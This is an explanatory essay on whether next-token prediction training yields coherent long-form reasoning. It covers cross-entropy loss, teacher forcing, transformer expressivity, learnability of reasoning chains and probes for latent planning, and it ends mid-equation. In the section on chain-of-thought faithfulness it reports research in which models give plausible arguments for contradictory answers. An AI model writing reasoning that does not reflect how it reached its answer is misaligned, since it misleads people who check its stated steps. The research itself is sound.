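# Can next-token prediction training produce extended coherent reasoning?

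## What does it mean to train a model to predict the next token?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Developers first train the network on an enormous quantity of existing writing, repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to whatever actually came next. When someone asks the finished model for an essay or a proof, it writes one piece at a time, adding each piece to the text it uses to produce the next. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trace this approach to work that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published in 1948 and 1951.

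People disagree about whether next-token prediction training alone can produce long, coherent reasoning. Some of the disagreement is substantive, but some arises because "next-token prediction" refers to two different procedures, and because people also apply the phrase to products that have had a lot of other training.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Networks can only do arithmetic, so software cuts the text into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers, according to an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The lists start out random, and training adjusts them until tokens with related meanings have similar lists. The list for "raccoon", for example, ends up closer to the list for "rabbit" than to the list for "table". For simplicity, we treat each word as one token from here on.

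*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates a model's output with the opening "So long and thanks for". In this example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and most of these probabilities are tiny.

After the network produces that list, a separate and much simpler step picks a token from it, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Always taking the most probable token tends to produce formulaic or repetitive text, according to CSET, so developers keep some randomness and control it with a setting called temperature.

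Training is a loop of guessing, checking and updating. On the text "Mary had a little lamb", the network receives "Mary" and outputs a probability for each possible next word. The training program looks up the true next word, "had", and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters) to make "had" more probable after "Mary". Then it does the same for "Mary had", and so on through the text.

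The check needs a number for how bad the guess was, and that number is the loss:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the true next token)

The general formula, called cross-entropy, compares the model's whole list of probabilities with the correct list. The correct list has a 1 for the word that came next and a 0 for every other word, so only the term for that word remains, as lecture slides from Vassar (2025) show. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if the model gave that word a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

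The loss for each token depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text reads "the room wasn't just big, it was enormous", the model gets no credit for the probability it gave to "huge". But "huge" appears in similar sentences elsewhere, and over a large body of text, a model minimizes its average loss by matching its probabilities to how often each continuation occurs. Training therefore pushes the model toward accurate probabilities for all possible next tokens rather than a single best guess.

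### From one token to a whole passage

A model that outputs odds for one token at a time also fixes the odds of every longer passage. The link is the chain rule of probability. For a passage of tokens r₁ to rₙ:

P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × P(r₃ | r₁, r₂) × … × P(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact and requires no assumptions about language. P(r₂ | r₁) is by definition P(r₁, r₂) divided by P(r₁), so when the terms are multiplied, each denominator cancels the numerator of the term before it, leaving the probability of the whole passage.

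One possible continuation of the textbook's opening is the three tokens "all the fish". Jurafsky and Martin give "all" a probability of 0.44, and "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all". Suppose the model then gives "fish" a probability of 0.90.

| Token | What comes before it | Probability | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | So long and thanks for | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| the | So long and thanks for all | 0.77 | 0.26 |
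| fish | So long and thanks for all the | 0.90 (supposed) | 0.11 |

The probability of the whole continuation is 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.90, or about 0.305. The three losses add up to 1.19, which is also −log(0.305), because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Lowering the sum of the token-by-token losses is therefore the same as raising the probability of the entire passage. Next-token training optimises the probability of the whole text, split into one-token parts, so the complaint that it concerns only the next word is wrong in this respect.

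Developers usually report the average loss per token, which is about 0.40 here. This average is also called log-perplexity (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). In November 2026, OpenAI published this figure for its own models, measured on code from its internal codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 (KIberblick, 2026, *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*), which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the true next token. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. Losses can be compared only if they are measured on the same text, because some text is easier to predict.

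### Two procedures with one name

"Next-token prediction" refers both to how developers train a model and to how the model generates text. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that much of the debate confuses the two.

The training procedure is called teacher forcing. At each position, the model receives the true earlier tokens from the text, and the loss measures how much probability it gave to the true next token. The model's predictions at earlier positions don't affect its input. In the fish example, the model receives "all the" before it predicts "fish", even if it would have started with "your" when generating text itself. Since every input comes from the text, the program can prepare the inputs and targets for all positions in advance. A training example is a sequence of tokens paired with the same sequence shifted by one.

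When the model is in use, each new token comes from the model's output rather than from an existing text. In autoregressive generation, the system picks a token from that output, appends it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text to pick the next one. If the system samples randomly using the textbook's probabilities, the first token will be something other than "all" 56% of the time. If it is "your", every later probability is conditional on "your". Plain generation only appends tokens, so the model can later write "actually, that was wrong", but it cannot remove "your".

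Teacher forcing scores P(rᵢ | prompt, true r₁ … rᵢ₋₁), while generation samples from P(rᵢ | prompt, the model's own r₁ … rᵢ₋₁). Researchers call this mismatch in the earlier tokens exposure bias. After one wrong token, the model is continuing a kind of text that its training may never have included. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) lists exposure bias among the known pitfalls of teacher forcing.

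### What the model recomputes at each token

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has only the text so far to go on when it predicts each token, but it doesn't start from nothing each time, because it can reuse what it computed for earlier tokens.

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention lets the computation at one position use information from earlier positions. Each token gets three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, then combines their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match more closely. Information flows only from left to right, so later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones, and the system can store them for reuse. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes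 the usual procedure, in which the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores the keys and values from every layer. At each later step, the model passes only the new token through the layers, adds its keys and values to the store, and attends over everything in it.

The intermediate results of earlier steps remain available to later ones through the stored keys and values. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats this store as the model's memory state, which is a fair description, but the tokens so far determine everything in it. If the store were deleted, running the model on the same text again would reproduce the same keys and values, though this would take longer than reading them from the store.

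The number of layers, however, is fixed. In the standard design, each token gets one pass through the layers, whether it is hard or easy. *An Intuitive Explanation of Large Language Models* centres its account on this limit. One way around it is to write more tokens, since each new token brings another pass. This is part of the appeal of a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Experiments are needed to determine how much planning fits inside a single pass. The one-token output format cannot by itself confirm the physicist Stephen Wolfram's claim that the model has no global plan.

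### Base models and deployed assistants

A base model is a model trained only to predict the next token of text, a stage developers call pretraining. It continues documents, which is not quite the same as answering people. In an example from CSET, the most likely continuation of "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit" is the function. If the line is instead a request beginning "Please write", a base model will probably not give a useful answer, because requests in existing text are often followed by something other than what was requested.

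The models behind ChatGPT and Claude started as base models, which developers then trained further. The first stage, which Jurafsky and Martin call instruction tuning, continues the training on instructions paired with good responses. Only the text changes, and the objective is still next-token prediction with teacher forcing, but the result is no longer called a base model. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces whole outputs, a person or program scores them, and the training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning differs from the earlier training because the model works from its own tokens and the score applies to the whole output. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

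Models with roughly the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 are one such pair, with capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Whether next-token training can produce extended coherent reasoning is therefore, strictly, a question about base models. Deployed assistants have had further training, so neither a brilliant proof nor a blunder from one shows what next-token training alone can do. The question still matters in practice because the later stages of training build on the base model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) goes further, arguing that the many methods of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and has reasons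 to favour a measure on which OpenAI is improving fast, but the view is common among people who build these systems.

### What counts as coherent

An output is coherent when its parts agree with one another, follow from what came before and serve the purpose of the whole. A five-day travel plan is incoherent if day two ends in Rome and day three starts from a hotel in Paris, with no journey in between. It is also incoherent if the days connect but all the hotels are expensive and the traveller asked for a cheap trip, even though no line conflicts with the lines around it. A fluently written plan can have either fault. Coherence is also distinct from truth, since an argument can follow logically from a false premise.

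Failures of this sort barely affect the training loss. *An Intuitive Explanation of Large Language Models* suggests, as a pet theory, that a sound 500-word exposition and one with a critical conceptual error may differ in only a few words. Suppose the correctness of a 500-token text depends on one token, and one model gives the right choice a probability of 0.5 while another gives it 0.05. If their predictions match everywhere else, their average losses differ by less than 0.005. Yet across generations of models, the average loss has been a better guide than this example suggests. Raschka finds it fascinating how well log-perplexity, which is the same average, still tracks perceived performance in real use. Whatever lowers the average seems to improve coherence a fair amount too, though a correlation across released products can't show how much pretraining alone contributed.

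### Representing, learning and generating

Asking whether a next-token predictor can reason at length runs together three questions that have different kinds of answer.

One question is which distributions over texts a next-token predictor can represent. Bachmann and Nagarajan state that, by the chain rule of probability, it can represent any of them if it has enough context, memory and computation. This includes the distribution of flawless proofs. If the predictor's next-token probabilities equal the distribution's conditional probabilities, sampling from it token by token reproduces the distribution. The condition matters because a real transformer has a fixed number of layers, but generating one token at a time does not in principle limit which distributions can be represented.

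The chain rule guarantees that a perfect next-token predictor exists, much as a perfect predictor of grandmaster chess moves would by definition play grandmaster chess. But the chain rule does not guarantee that teacher forcing on a finite amount of text will produce that predictor. Bachmann and Nagarajan's main claim is that teacher forcing fails to do so for some tasks, even when the task is easy and the network could represent the solution.

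When a model generates text, it continues from its own earlier output. Even if it had learned excellent probabilities for every passage of real text, it could still go wrong, because one unlucky token can leave it continuing a passage that nobody would have written.

If a base model reliably writes long coherent arguments on new problems, then it can represent them and its training taught it to. A failure is much less informative. An incoherent essay might come from a network too small to represent a good one, from training that settled on a shortcut, or from a single early mistake, and the essay looks much the same in each case, though the remedies differ. If the model has learned good probabilities but makes an occasional mistake, Bachmann and Nagarajan note, an added program that checks the output and backs up after an error could recover the right answer. If training never taught the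 model the right next token, they argue that no such program can extract a plan from it, and that the program could at most catch an answer the model had guessed correctly by chance.

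## Why might predicting text teach a model to reason?

A model that chooses one token at a time can still choose based on which tokens are likely to come much later. Suppose a person describing lunch says "an apple" 60% of the time, "a pear" 30% of the time and "an orange" 10% of the time. The first token should therefore be "an" with probability 0.7, the total for apple and orange. After "an", the probability of "apple" should be 0.6 divided by 0.7, or about 0.86. A model with these probabilities produces "an apple" as often as the person does, and its choice of first token reflects which fruits are likely to follow.

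The right probability for the first word of a proof is the total probability of all the proofs that begin with that word. This argument, the chain-rule defence of next-token prediction, is a good answer to anyone who thinks that producing one token at a time rules out global structure.

The chain rule proves very little else, since an impossibly large table listing every passage and its right continuation would satisfy it too. The right probabilities can also be very hard to compute. If a web page on cryptography contains "the prime factors of" followed by a 600-digit number, the correct next-token probabilities exist, but no published method could compute them in a reasonable time.

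### What the loss rewards

A more ambitious argument is that to predict some tokens, and so lower its loss, a model would have to be able to reproduce the results that text records, such as the total of a bill, the outcome of an experiment or the solution to a crime. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, each made a version of this argument in 2023. Sutskever's example is a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the culprit. To give the right name a high probability, a model has to work out who did it from the clues.

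Yudkowsky argues that training on human writing doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. A poet may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict as it goes along. The model also has to predict the results in a table of experiments, which the person typing the table only had to copy. So greater ability continues to reduce the loss after the model has matched the writers.

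That much seems right, but a model may not learn to reason even if the loss rewards reasoning. Training uses a finite amount of text and a finite network, and learning shallower patterns also lowers the loss.

A model can get better at predicting the digits of a product without learning to multiply. The product of 4,817 and 3,962 is 19,084,954. A model that knows nothing about multiplication might give each of the eight digits a probability of 0.1, for a total loss of about 18.4. But the last digit follows from 7 × 2, and a rough estimate of just under 20 million gives the first two. Learning these shortcuts can cut the loss by a third or more. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) reports a similar pattern on products of four-digit numbers. GPT-3.5 got 61.9% of the digits right but only 1.2% of the complete answers, and GPT-4 got 61.8% of the digits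 and 5.3% of the answers. Both models had been further trained as assistants, so the figures don't isolate the effect of next-token training, but they do show how many digits a system can get right without being able to do the task.

The detective novel example has a related problem. The culprit's name is one token among perhaps 100,000, so predicting it correctly barely affects the average loss. A model can reduce its loss far more by learning grammar and common phrases, which doesn't require working out who committed the crime.

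Malach also tested how far such gains go. He trained a model on simple children's stories. The model had no attention and scored each possible next token with a weighted sum over the previous 64 tokens. GPT-4 graded the model's stories at 5.9 for consistency, against 7.0 for a small transformer's. In one of them, Alice is tired, puts a blanket on the ground for a nap and starts to cry, then hears a noise, which is a nearby tree. The sentences are grammatical and each is loosely related to the one before, so a predictor can do this much without keeping track of what happens in the story.

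This objection weakens somewhat as models improve. Once a model has learned grammar and common facts, more of its remaining loss comes from tokens that are hard to predict, and better reasoning becomes one of the few ways left to reduce that loss. How much reasoning improves this way depends on the data, the size of the network, and whether the network can do the required computation in the forward passes available to it. Theorists understand the last of these factors best.

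### What fits inside one pass

The obvious way to find the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of swaps is to apply the swaps one at a time. A faster way is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

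Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) make this precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. Earlier work had shown that a transformer answering straight after its input can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a depth that stays fixed however long the input is, a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input length, and gates that can take a majority vote. Tracking five cups through a list of swaps lies outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals another class, NC¹, and theorists expect the two to differ. The limit concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a network with many layers may still handle short lists of swaps well.

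Writing out steps gets around the limit because each written token enters the network at the bottom layer. The stored keys and values only let a layer read what the layer below it produced at earlier positions, so information in the store can only move up through the layers. A result from the top layer therefore can't reach the bottom layer of a later pass unless the model writes it down. If the model writes out the order of the cups after each swap, each pass has to apply only one swap.

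Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much power different numbers of written steps add:

| Steps written for an input of length n | What transformers can solve | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Whether a string has an odd number of 1s |
| About log n | At most, problems that need very little memory | No problem known to benefit |
| About n | Every problem a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, and some others | The order of five shuffled cups |
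| About n² | Also includes route-finding problems | Whether one-way streets connect two places |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems computers can solve in polynomial time | Systems of linear equations |

A computation runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. This is the usual theoretical standard for a practical computation, but it is generous, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably infeasible.

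*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) proves that transformers with no limit on the number of steps can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. In the proof, each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current cell, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the cell's location, then uses attention to look up the last symbol written there. The construction needs idealised attention and a small change to the standard architecture.

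Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that transformers of constant size can solve basic arithmetic and equation problems by writing derivations in ordinary mathematical notation, which is closer to real use than a Turing machine's tape. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues showed that written steps also let a transformer with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need more layers as the problem grew.

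These theorems are about what a transformer could do with suitable parameters, which a person chose by hand in the proofs. They don't establish whether gradient training would find those parameters. Researchers often use a different problem to study that question.

### Learning parity with and without the steps

In the parity task, the learner receives a string of bits and must output 1 if a fixed subset of the positions contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The learner doesn't know which positions are in the subset. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) studies the version in which the subset contains half of the positions.

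Take inputs of ten bits, with five that count. In one training example, those five bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. They contain three 1s, so the answer is 1. A person could get there by keeping a running parity, which flips whenever the next bit is a 1:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bit that counts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

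Suppose the training data contain only the ten input bits and the final answer, and a learner has found four of the five positions. Its answer will be right whenever the fifth bit is 0 and wrong whenever it is 1. With random inputs, it will be right half the time, the same as a learner that has found nothing. Gradient training follows small improvements, and here there are none until the whole subset is right. There are 252 ways to choose five positions out of ten, which is manageable, but about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 out of 100.

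Now suppose the data also include the running parity. The first written token always equals one of the ten input bits, so the learner can compare it with each of them. A wrong candidate matches half the time, so its chance of matching on all of 20 examples is about one in a million. The second token equals the first, flipped if a particular second bit is 1, and again there are at most ten candidates. Finding all five positions takes at most 50 such comparisons, and the 100-bit version takes at most 5,000.

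This task is hard to learn with methods like gradient descent, which developers use to train language models. In principle, though, a transformer could compute parity in one pass, because a small circuit of vote-counting components can do it. The task is also easier for some other learning methods. For example, a program that solves simultaneous equations can find the subset from a modest number of error-free examples.

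Wies and colleagues prove the contrast mathematically. They use a simple recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, and their steps combine bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, instead of keeping a running total. When the training data includes these steps, the number of training updates needed grows only polynomially with the length of the input. They then extend the result to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these problems cannot be learned efficiently by any method when the training data gives only the answers.

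The proof also shows that when the network generates from its own earlier steps, its chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of its error rates at each step under teacher forcing, where it receives the true earlier steps as input. With 50 steps and an error rate of 0.1% at each, the final answer is wrong at most 5% of the time.

Malach's main theorem is that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset of written steps that will teach the function to a next-token predictor, even one that only takes weighted sums of its input. Much of a model's ability to compute such functions therefore comes from the written steps and from generating one token at a time, and less from its architecture than one might think. His multiplication experiment supports this. He trained a network without attention on examples that spelled out the school method, and it got 96.9%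 of the products exactly right. The comparison with GPT-4 isn't fair, because his network was trained only on multiplication, but it is striking that such a crude design could do the task at all.

The drawback is that the examples must be longer. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a task requires its length complexity. In the parity task, a learner that combines several bits at each step needs fewer steps, but the difficulty of learning each step grows exponentially with the number of bits it combines.

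A learner can need far fewer examples to learn a long chain of reasoning if it sees the steps and not just the final answers. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) relates the number of examples to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of predictors is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. If the learner sees only final answers, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to the VC dimension times T, the number of steps. If it sees the steps, the VC dimension times the logarithm of T is enough. For a chain of 1,000 steps, the multiplier falls from 1,000 to about 7, ignoring constants.

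Training takes less data because the model uses the same predictor at every step. Each token in a worked example helps train that one function, so the model doesn't have to learn 1,000 different ones.

Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) remove even the logarithm in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*. They train several predictors on random resamples of the data and, at each step, write the token that most of them predict. Their bound on the number of examples doesn't depend on the length of the chain, even though they count a chain as wrong if it contains a single wrong token. The vote helps because different predictors tend to go wrong at different steps. An ordinary language model is a single predictor, and a single predictor that fits all the training chains can still need a number of examples that grows with log T, though that growth is slow.

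All these positive results for chains assume that the training data contain every step, without mistakes, and that some predictor in the class under study could have produced those steps. Some ordinary text does show the steps, such as worked solutions in textbooks and forum posts where people explain how they got an answer. But published proofs usually omit the dead ends, and most writing gives conclusions with little of the work behind them. The theorems are therefore good evidence that next-token training can teach extended reasoning from the right data, but much weaker evidence that internet text is the right data. When steps are missing, next-token training can fail on tasks that look easy, and reinforcement learning is one way to supply the missing steps.

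### When no document contains the whole chain

A model may not need to see complete chains of reasoning if it can join short pieces. Prystawski, Li and Goodman proposed a theory along these lines. As *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) summarises it, the written steps in a chain of thought trace a path through a network of related ideas, from the information in the prompt to the answer.

Most documents are local, meaning that they discuss closely connected things and leave out the rest. Suppose some documents describe a town's climate and others describe which crops grow in which climates, but none mentions both the town and its crops. The first group implies a 90% chance that the town is wet. The second implies that farmers grow rice in 80% of wet places and 10% of dry ones. If asked whether the town grows rice, the model may rely on how common rice is overall, because it has never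 seen the town and rice mentioned together.

If the model writes about the town's climate first, both steps are familiar. It will write "wet" 90% of the time and "dry" 10% of the time, then end with rice 80% of the time after "wet" and 10% of the time after "dry". The chance that it ends with rice is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73, which is correct if the town affects the crop only through its climate. The model can produce this chain through ordinary next-token prediction at each step, even though nobody wrote the whole chain down.

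This is probably the most promising reply to the worry about missing steps, since it shows how a base model could produce an argument that appears nowhere in its training text. But the model still has to pick a useful path. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* cites evidence that language models are greedy reasoners, which struggle to explore several paths and tend to follow whichever one their existing biases favour. The rice example has only one relevant intermediate step, but a long proof may have thousands of plausible next steps, and local familiarity is little help in choosing one that advances the proof.

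### Are the written steps reasoning?

The case so far assumes that the steps a model writes do what they appear to do. The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) argues that this assumption is mostly wishful thinking. It accepts that writing intermediate tokens improves accuracy, but argues that we shouldn't read them as an account of how the model reached its answer.

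Their best evidence comes from transformers they trained on mazes, each paired with the correct path and a record of the search that found it. The records came from A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, so a program could check whether each step of a model's own record was valid. The trained models often produced a correct path after an invalid record. The validity of the record was only loosely related to the correctness of the path, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

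The researchers then paired each maze with the search record of a different maze. Models trained only on these swapped records did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and sometimes better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed swapped and correct records. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that a consistent pattern in the data may matter more than what the tokens mean.

In another test, models trained on complicated mazes had to cross a space with no walls. A* would need very little work to do this, but the models often wrote very long records, sometimes until they reached their length limit. The length of a chain of thought is therefore a poor measure of how hard a problem is, at least when the problem is unfamiliar.

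The effect also appears outside mazes. When the group trained existing Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, training on incorrect intermediate steps paired with correct answers led to better results than training on correct steps. The group suggests that intermediate tokens work as additions to the prompt. On this account, some extra text makes a correct answer to a given task more likely, and training teaches the model to produce that text, which need not make sense to a person.

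Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) describes several other reasons for doubt. A 2024 paper from New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes replace a chain of thought. A 2025 study of openly available reasoning models found that 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answer, and that removing half of them barely hurt performance.

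A model can also write a plausible argument for a conclusion it reached in some other way. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible-looking argument each time. The rate reached 13% in one production model, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode on, both of which were trained to write long chains of thought.

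The dots weaken the case for chain of thought less than they seem to. A row of dots is the same whatever the problem, so it can't carry a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. It gives the model more positions at which to work in parallel, but no more layers. By Merrill and Sabharwal's argument, dots can't replace real steps on long serial problems such as the cups. On those problems, something in the written text has to record the state of the computation, although it could be in a code that no person would recognise.

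The swapped records are similarly limited as evidence. If a model can find the path after writing a record of the wrong maze, it is probably solving the maze in a way that doesn't depend on the record's content. This shows that the content was unnecessary for those mazes, but a model may still need it for harder problems.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that when DeepSeek R1 writes "aha", the word can't signal a sudden realisation, because the model has no internal state to change and the next pass differs only by one extra token. They are right that the model carries no hidden memory between tokens beyond what the text determines. But the pass that made "aha" likely may have detected an error in the lines above it. Whether it did has to be tested, because the absence of hidden memory doesn't settle the question.

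A more direct test is to edit a step and see whether the answer changes. In the parity example, suppose we change the third running parity from 0 to 1. A model that computes each step from the last will then end with 0 instead of 1. A model that ignores its steps will still answer 1, and so will one that corrects the error and carries on. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models mostly withstand such edits but become significantly less efficient. Robustness alone would fit either ignoring the steps or repairing them, but the loss of efficiency fits repair better.

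*CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) makes a more conceptual objection, that a chain of thought merely constrains a model to imitate the form of reasoning it saw in training. But imitation and reasoning are less distinct than this suggests, since a network that correctly imitates the running-parity procedure on a string it has never seen has computed that string's parity. The serious part of the objection is about generalisation. A model that has copied only the surface form of a procedure will fail on unfamiliar problems, as the maze models did in open space.

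People who build the models are mostly unimpressed by the negative results. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that a well-known critical paper from Apple was "wrong" and that its findings reflected a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Bubeck said that the model reasoned as a human would, without software to check the proof along the way, and that anyone could read the chain of thought. But the text OpenAI had released was a rewritten summary, prepared by two human experts with the help of another model, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the original steps were sound.

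The two sides are closer than they sound. Kambhampati calls the results wondrous, and every researcher Quanta interviewed accepted that findings from smaller, open models may not carry over to the latest ones. Kambhampati and colleagues limit their claim to what a reader can infer from the tokens and leave open how the tokens help the model. The learnability theorems don't contradict that claim. They show that meaningful steps can make hard tasks learnable, and the maze experiments show that a model can get right answers even when its steps are invalid.

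The second finding is more troubling for long coherent outputs. A user who needs only the answer can check the path through the maze and ignore the rest, but someone who asks for a proof or a plan needs the steps to be valid. An invalid argument is then a failure even if its conclusion is correct.

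## Do these models plan beyond the token they are writing?

A model can write out a plan in its chain of thought. Whether it also forms plans that it doesn't write down is a separate question, which in early 2023 was debated in relation to ChatGPT's stories. In *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, Stephen Wolfram stressed that ChatGPT adds one word at a time. In a talk around the same time, he said that ChatGPT has no global plan for what is going to happen.

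Bill Benzon, a writer who had been studying ChatGPT's stories, thought this was wrong. When he typed "Tell me a story" in separate sessions, he kept getting stories with the same five parts: an opening situation, a disturbance, a plan, its execution, and a celebration. He compared ChatGPT to a jazz soloist, who knows when the solo ends without knowing which notes are coming.

Commenters replied that ChatGPT carries only the text from one token to the next, so any plan it has after writing "Once upon a" must be rebuilt from the text once it has written "Once upon a time". One of them also asked what would happen if a person wrote the first half of such a story and ChatGPT finished it. The second half would presumably have the usual structure, even though ChatGPT hadn't planned the first half.

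That is a good objection to inferring a plan from a story's shape, because a predictor that had learned what usually follows a disturbance would produce the same five parts. The point about rebuilding is weaker than it seems, because a plan formed in the first sentence could remain available in the stored keys and values until the last one.

Some tasks are more revealing than stories because the first token depends on a calculation that comes later. In 2023, GPT-4 was asked to turn 4 into 50 by combining three functions: f squares a number, g adds 2 and h multiplies by 3. The answer is g(h(f(4))), since 4 squared is 16, tripling that gives 48, and adding 2 gives 50. The notation puts the last function first, so the model has to work out the whole calculation before it writes the first letter. GPT-4 answered f(g(h(4))), and when asked for the value of that expression, it correctly gave 196.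 It could find the right answer if told to try several combinations first. The failure suggests that GPT-4 wasn't looking ahead, but it could also mean that the calculation was too long for one pass through the network.

### What would count as a plan

People use "plan" to mean at least three things in this debate. The first is that the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers each layer produces at each position) contain information about later tokens. The second is that the model uses this information to choose the current token. The third is that the information persists, so the model can reuse it when producing later tokens instead of computing it again.

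A model can have information about future tokens without using it to plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Someone could probably predict many future tokens from its hidden states, but the task requires no planning. Similarly, in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already have "Austin" in its hidden states at the word "Texas", but it doesn't need to know the answer to write "is".

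Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to output that word later, beyond the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write something that prepares for the word. A model meets both conditions if it completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" and wrote "an" because "accountant" was coming.

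### Reading later tokens from hidden states

The simplest way to look for information about later tokens is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts something about the upcoming text from a hidden state. In an early example, Future Lens (2023), Koyena Pal and colleagues predicted several upcoming tokens from a single hidden state.

In ordinary text, a model's information about later tokens drops off quickly with distance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict later tokens from three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters as the models continued passages from a large text collection. The probes' accuracy fell with each extra token of distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did about as well as guessing from how common each word is.

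In rhyming couplets, however, probes at the line break predicted the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later on average, far better than the probes on ordinary text predicted words at that distance. They also did better than probes on the words just after the break, and in all three model families this advantage was larger in the largest model than in the smallest. The hidden state at the line break evidently contains information specific to the rhyme.

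But the probe may be finding information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with a prompt that gave the opening sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence introducing an animal. In some of the models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The researchers then replaced every layer's hidden state at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The words leading up to the animal weren't specific to it either. In one sentence, "a small, curious fox" darted into the garage, but "small, curious" could describe many animals.

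### Why teacher forcing can reward foresight

It may seem odd that next-token training would put information about later tokens there in the first place. Each prediction has its own loss, after all. But training minimises the sum of those losses, and attention connects the positions. Write hᵢ for the hidden states at position i and ℓᵢ for the loss on the prediction made there. The effect of a small change in hᵢ on the total loss L is:

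∂L/∂hᵢ = ∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂hᵢ + … + ∂ℓₙ/∂hᵢ

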